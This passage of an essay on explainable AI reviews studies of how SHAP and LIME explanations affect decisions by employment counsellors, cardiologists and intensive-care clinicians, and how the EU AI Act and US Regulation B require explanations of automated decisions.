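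Tešić and Hahn tested counterfactuals, but there is less controlled evidence on SHAP displays. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment at a European public employment service. Counsellors used a model's risk score to help assess whether newly registered people would remain unemployed for a year or more. In three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features selected by SHAP, while 77 counsellors in three other centres did not. Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief.

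Wan and colleagues attribute this to counsellors giving the disputed feature too much causal weight and neglecting the others. That is plausible, but the experiment measured decisions, not beliefs about what causes unemployment. It also assigned whole centres to each condition, and with only six centres, a difference between them could look like an effect of the explanations. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) likewise found that attributions helped decision makers little and sometimes led to worse decisions. Neither result shows that a SHAP chart makes people believe in false causes, but both count against assuming that it helps them decide.

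### What clinicians want to do with the features

Doctors look to explanations for something to treat. *An Explainable AI Application (AF'fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (She, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool developed with 23 cardiologists in Japan for following up patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after a procedure to correct it. The final version used SHAP to show how seven features of a patient's electrocardiogram contributed to a risk score. The seven cardiologists who tested it liked the explanations, but a key request was "Then what should I do?"

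She and colleagues report that the physicians regarded each feature as a "treatable item". An earlier version, which highlighted parts of the heart trace itself, had not prompted this interpretation. Named features were easier to understand, but they also led physicians to expect that dealing with each one would lower the risk. She and colleagues say cardiologists should be warned that a feature such as an unusually long P wave (the part of the trace produced by the heart's upper chambers) is a sign of the condition and does not identify an underlying cause such as heavy drinking or sleep apnoea.

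A study of seven volunteers from one hospital cannot show how common the expectation is. The researchers had also trained the model to predict who would develop atrial fibrillation for the first time, but the cardiologists read its score as the risk of a recurrence, a mismatch that no explanation would have revealed.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. The researchers showed them correct predictions that a patient would deteriorate, each with two different explanations. The disagreement bothered few of them as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient anyway. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. An explanation that is wrong about causes may do little harm when clinicians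 use the alert only to decide whom to examine.

Ten of the 14 wanted explanations to show actionable data, such as trends in breathing rate or blood pressure, instead of routine facts such as length of stay. That request is reasonable for a busy ward, but if a model relies on length of stay and the designers hide it, the explanation becomes less faithful to the model, and the remaining features are the ones a doctor is most likely to treat.

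Twelve of the 14 also said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes. An explanation that cites low blood pressure would fit what almost any doctor believes about sepsis, whether or not the model had used it sensibly.

Research on sepsis models offers little help with these questions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 included explanations, mostly rankings of features for the whole dataset. Few studies connected the explanations to a treatment decision, a risk threshold or anything that clinicians did, and only three of the 75 evaluated a model prospectively.

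### Should hospitals ask for explanations at all?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that people mostly should not act on post-hoc explanations. Like other critics of post-hoc methods, they object that an explanation may rationalise an answer without showing how the model reached it, and they call the understanding it gives "ersatz". They add that such explanations don't make the model more accurate or safer, and they would rather have regulators demand good clinical trials.

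*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes three neural networks that detected stages of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, each with an accuracy above 82%. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. All three explanations may have been faithful, because the networks may have learned to use different regions. But a neurologist could not have learned from any one of them where the disease damages the brain.

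Hildt also describes a Danish system that monitored emergency calls for cardiac arrests. It detected them faster than human dispatchers and missed fewer, but gave no reasons for its alerts. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without them. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have made dispatchers hesitate, but nobody has studied why they ignored the system, and its many false alarms are another possible reason.

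The case for explanations is much better when the reader wants to find faults in the model or its data. Developers learned from attributions that a text classifier relied on message headers and that X-ray networks relied on markers at the edge of the image. Similarly, if somebody types a systolic blood pressure of 12 instead of 120 and the sepsis alarm goes off, an explanation that puts blood pressure first can help a nurse find the error. The explanation needs to be true of the model, not of the disease, and the nurse can check it by correcting the entry and running the model again.

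*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes similar criticisms to Babic and colleagues, but accepts that attributions can suggest hypotheses. The two positions are compatible if a hospital uses explanations only for engineering and for checking the data, and uses trials to decide whether doctors should follow the alerts. Babic and colleagues' objection is still strong against a vendor who offers an explanation instead of a trial.

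### What the law requires

König and colleagues distinguish recourse from contesting a decision. Someone contesting a decision needs to know the model's actual grounds for it, even if these are unrelated to the real causes of the outcome, because the grounds may be what is wrong with the decision. Legal duties to explain decisions mostly serve to help people contest them.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them using certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and the triage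 of emergency patients. It does not cover a sepsis alarm that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Under the original Act, the right would apply from 2 August 2026. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has since moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems.

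American lenders have had a narrower duty for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

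Under the commentary, a lender may choose the reasons in more than one way. It may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. For a model that adds up separate factors, this is the same calculation as an interventional Shapley value. In the loan example, it gives 6 points for card use and 2 for debt payments, so card use is the main reason. A lender may instead compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If those people average 55% card use and debt payments of 10%, the differences are 1 point for card use and 4 for debt payments, so debt payments become the main reason.

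Either notice would accurately describe the lender's decision. An applicant who received the first might well open a second card, and an applicant who received the second might pay off the car loan. Neither law requires the lender to say which of these actions would make a default less likely.
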